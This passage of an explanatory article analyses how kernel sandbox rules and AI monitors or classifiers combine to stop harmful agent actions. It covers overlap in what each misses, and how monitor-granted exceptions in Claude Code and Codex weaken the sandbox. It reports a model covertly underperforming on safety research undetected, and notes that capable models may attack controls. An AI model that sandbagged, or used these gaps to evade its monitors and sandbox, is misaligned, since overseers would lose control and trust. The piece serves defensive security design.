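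In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its monitors mostly missed a model quietly doing worse work on some safety research. Kernel rules wouldn't have caught it either, because an agent can do a job badly without using any forbidden file or connection.

### When both layers miss the same attempts

A kernel rule and a monitor fail for different reasons, which is the main argument for using both. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 harmful attempts. A fixed policy refuses 60, and a monitor reviews the other 40. If the monitor misses 17 percent of the attempts it reviews, about 7 get through (0.17 × 40 = 6.8). The policy alone would have let through 40, and the monitor alone 17.

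This calculation assumes that the monitor catches the same share of those 40 attempts as it does of harmful attempts in general. Suppose it would miss 17 of the full 100. If all 17 are among the 40 that the policy allows, all 17 get through, and the policy has stopped only attempts that the monitor would have stopped anyway. If all 17 are among the 60 that the policy refuses, none gets through. The same two success rates are therefore consistent with anywhere from 0 to 17 attempts getting through.

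In practice, the result is probably worse than 7. A sensible policy allows what ordinary work requires, so the harmful attempts it lets through tend to resemble ordinary work, which makes them the hardest for a monitor to recognize. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, for instance, the agent was running as the user who had typed the request, so there was no basis for ordinary file permissions or a classifier to block the agent.

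The study of 1,053 testers allows a rough check of another pair of layers, a person and a monitor. The dangerous commands that auto mode missed seem to have been the ones that looked safest to people too. Auto mode missed 116. If the testers had been as alert to those as to the rest, they would have caught 13.6 percent of them, or about 16, but by Anthropic's figures they caught 6. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

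After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping and independent controls, some to prevent an attack, some to detect it and some to limit the damage. It also expects capable models to attack the controls. A kernel rule and a learned monitor are more independent than two learned monitors, because a message that fools a language model has no effect on a file label. But they aren't fully independent, because Claude Code enforces the classifier's decisions on Ana's computer, and an agent that took over her kernel could get around both.

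An operator can measure the overlap by running the same harmful attempts against the policy and the monitor separately and recording which ones each misses. The attempts that both miss matter more than either one's success rate. Neither company has published such a test of its sandbox and monitor.

### Monitors that can grant exceptions

In the invented example, an action runs only if the policy and the monitor both allow it. In Codex with Auto-review, approval from either the sandbox or the monitor is enough. When the sandbox refuses an action, the agent asks for an exception, and the monitor can let the action run anyway.

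The 40 attempts that the policy allows now run without review. If the agent requests an exception for each of the other 60 and the monitor wrongly approves 17 percent, about 10 more get through, for a total of about 50 instead of 7. The fixed policy would have stopped all 60, but now only the monitor can stop the actions it has the power to approve.

Claude Code works similarly when a user combines auto mode with the sandbox. If the sandbox blocks a command, the classifier decides whether the command may run again outside the sandbox. There it has the user's full access, even if it needed only one extra folder. In Ana's case, a rule that kept sandboxed commands away from her cloud keys would no longer apply. Anthropic adds that an existing allow rule for the command also approves the second attempt, so neither the classifier nor the user reviews it.

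The classifier also decides whether a command can reach network destinations that the sandbox doesn't already allow. To save time, Claude Code reuses an approval for the same destination until new content enters the conversation. This kind of exception is much narrower, since the command stays inside the sandbox and gains access to only one more host, but it still makes network access depend partly on the classifier's judgment instead of only on a fixed list.

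These exceptions are useful because people who find a sandbox too restrictive often turn it off or approve every request. A monitor that reviews 720 requests carefully is safer than a person who approves them all unread. Trębacz and colleagues accept that their design "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems, which is a good trade for a developer who would otherwise give the agent full access.

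Letting a monitor approve exceptions to the sandbox makes the sandbox a poor backstop, because a backstop has to hold when the monitor is wrong. Anthropic describes auto mode's classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". An operator who wants both kinds of protection can let the monitor refuse actions that the sandbox allows, but not approve actions that the sandbox forbids. In Claude Code, turning off unsandboxed retries removes the broadest exception, though administrators also have to check the list of excluded commands and lock the list of network destinations. In Codex, setting the approval policy to "never" means the reviewer gets no requests to approve, so the sandbox's limits stay in place.

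The agent will then fail at some legitimate tasks. OpenAI recommends handling frequent requests by expanding the sandbox only slightly, for example by adding one folder the agent often needs, instead of teaching the reviewer to keep approving the same request. A person then decides once, before the agent starts work, and the kernel can enforce that decision from then on.
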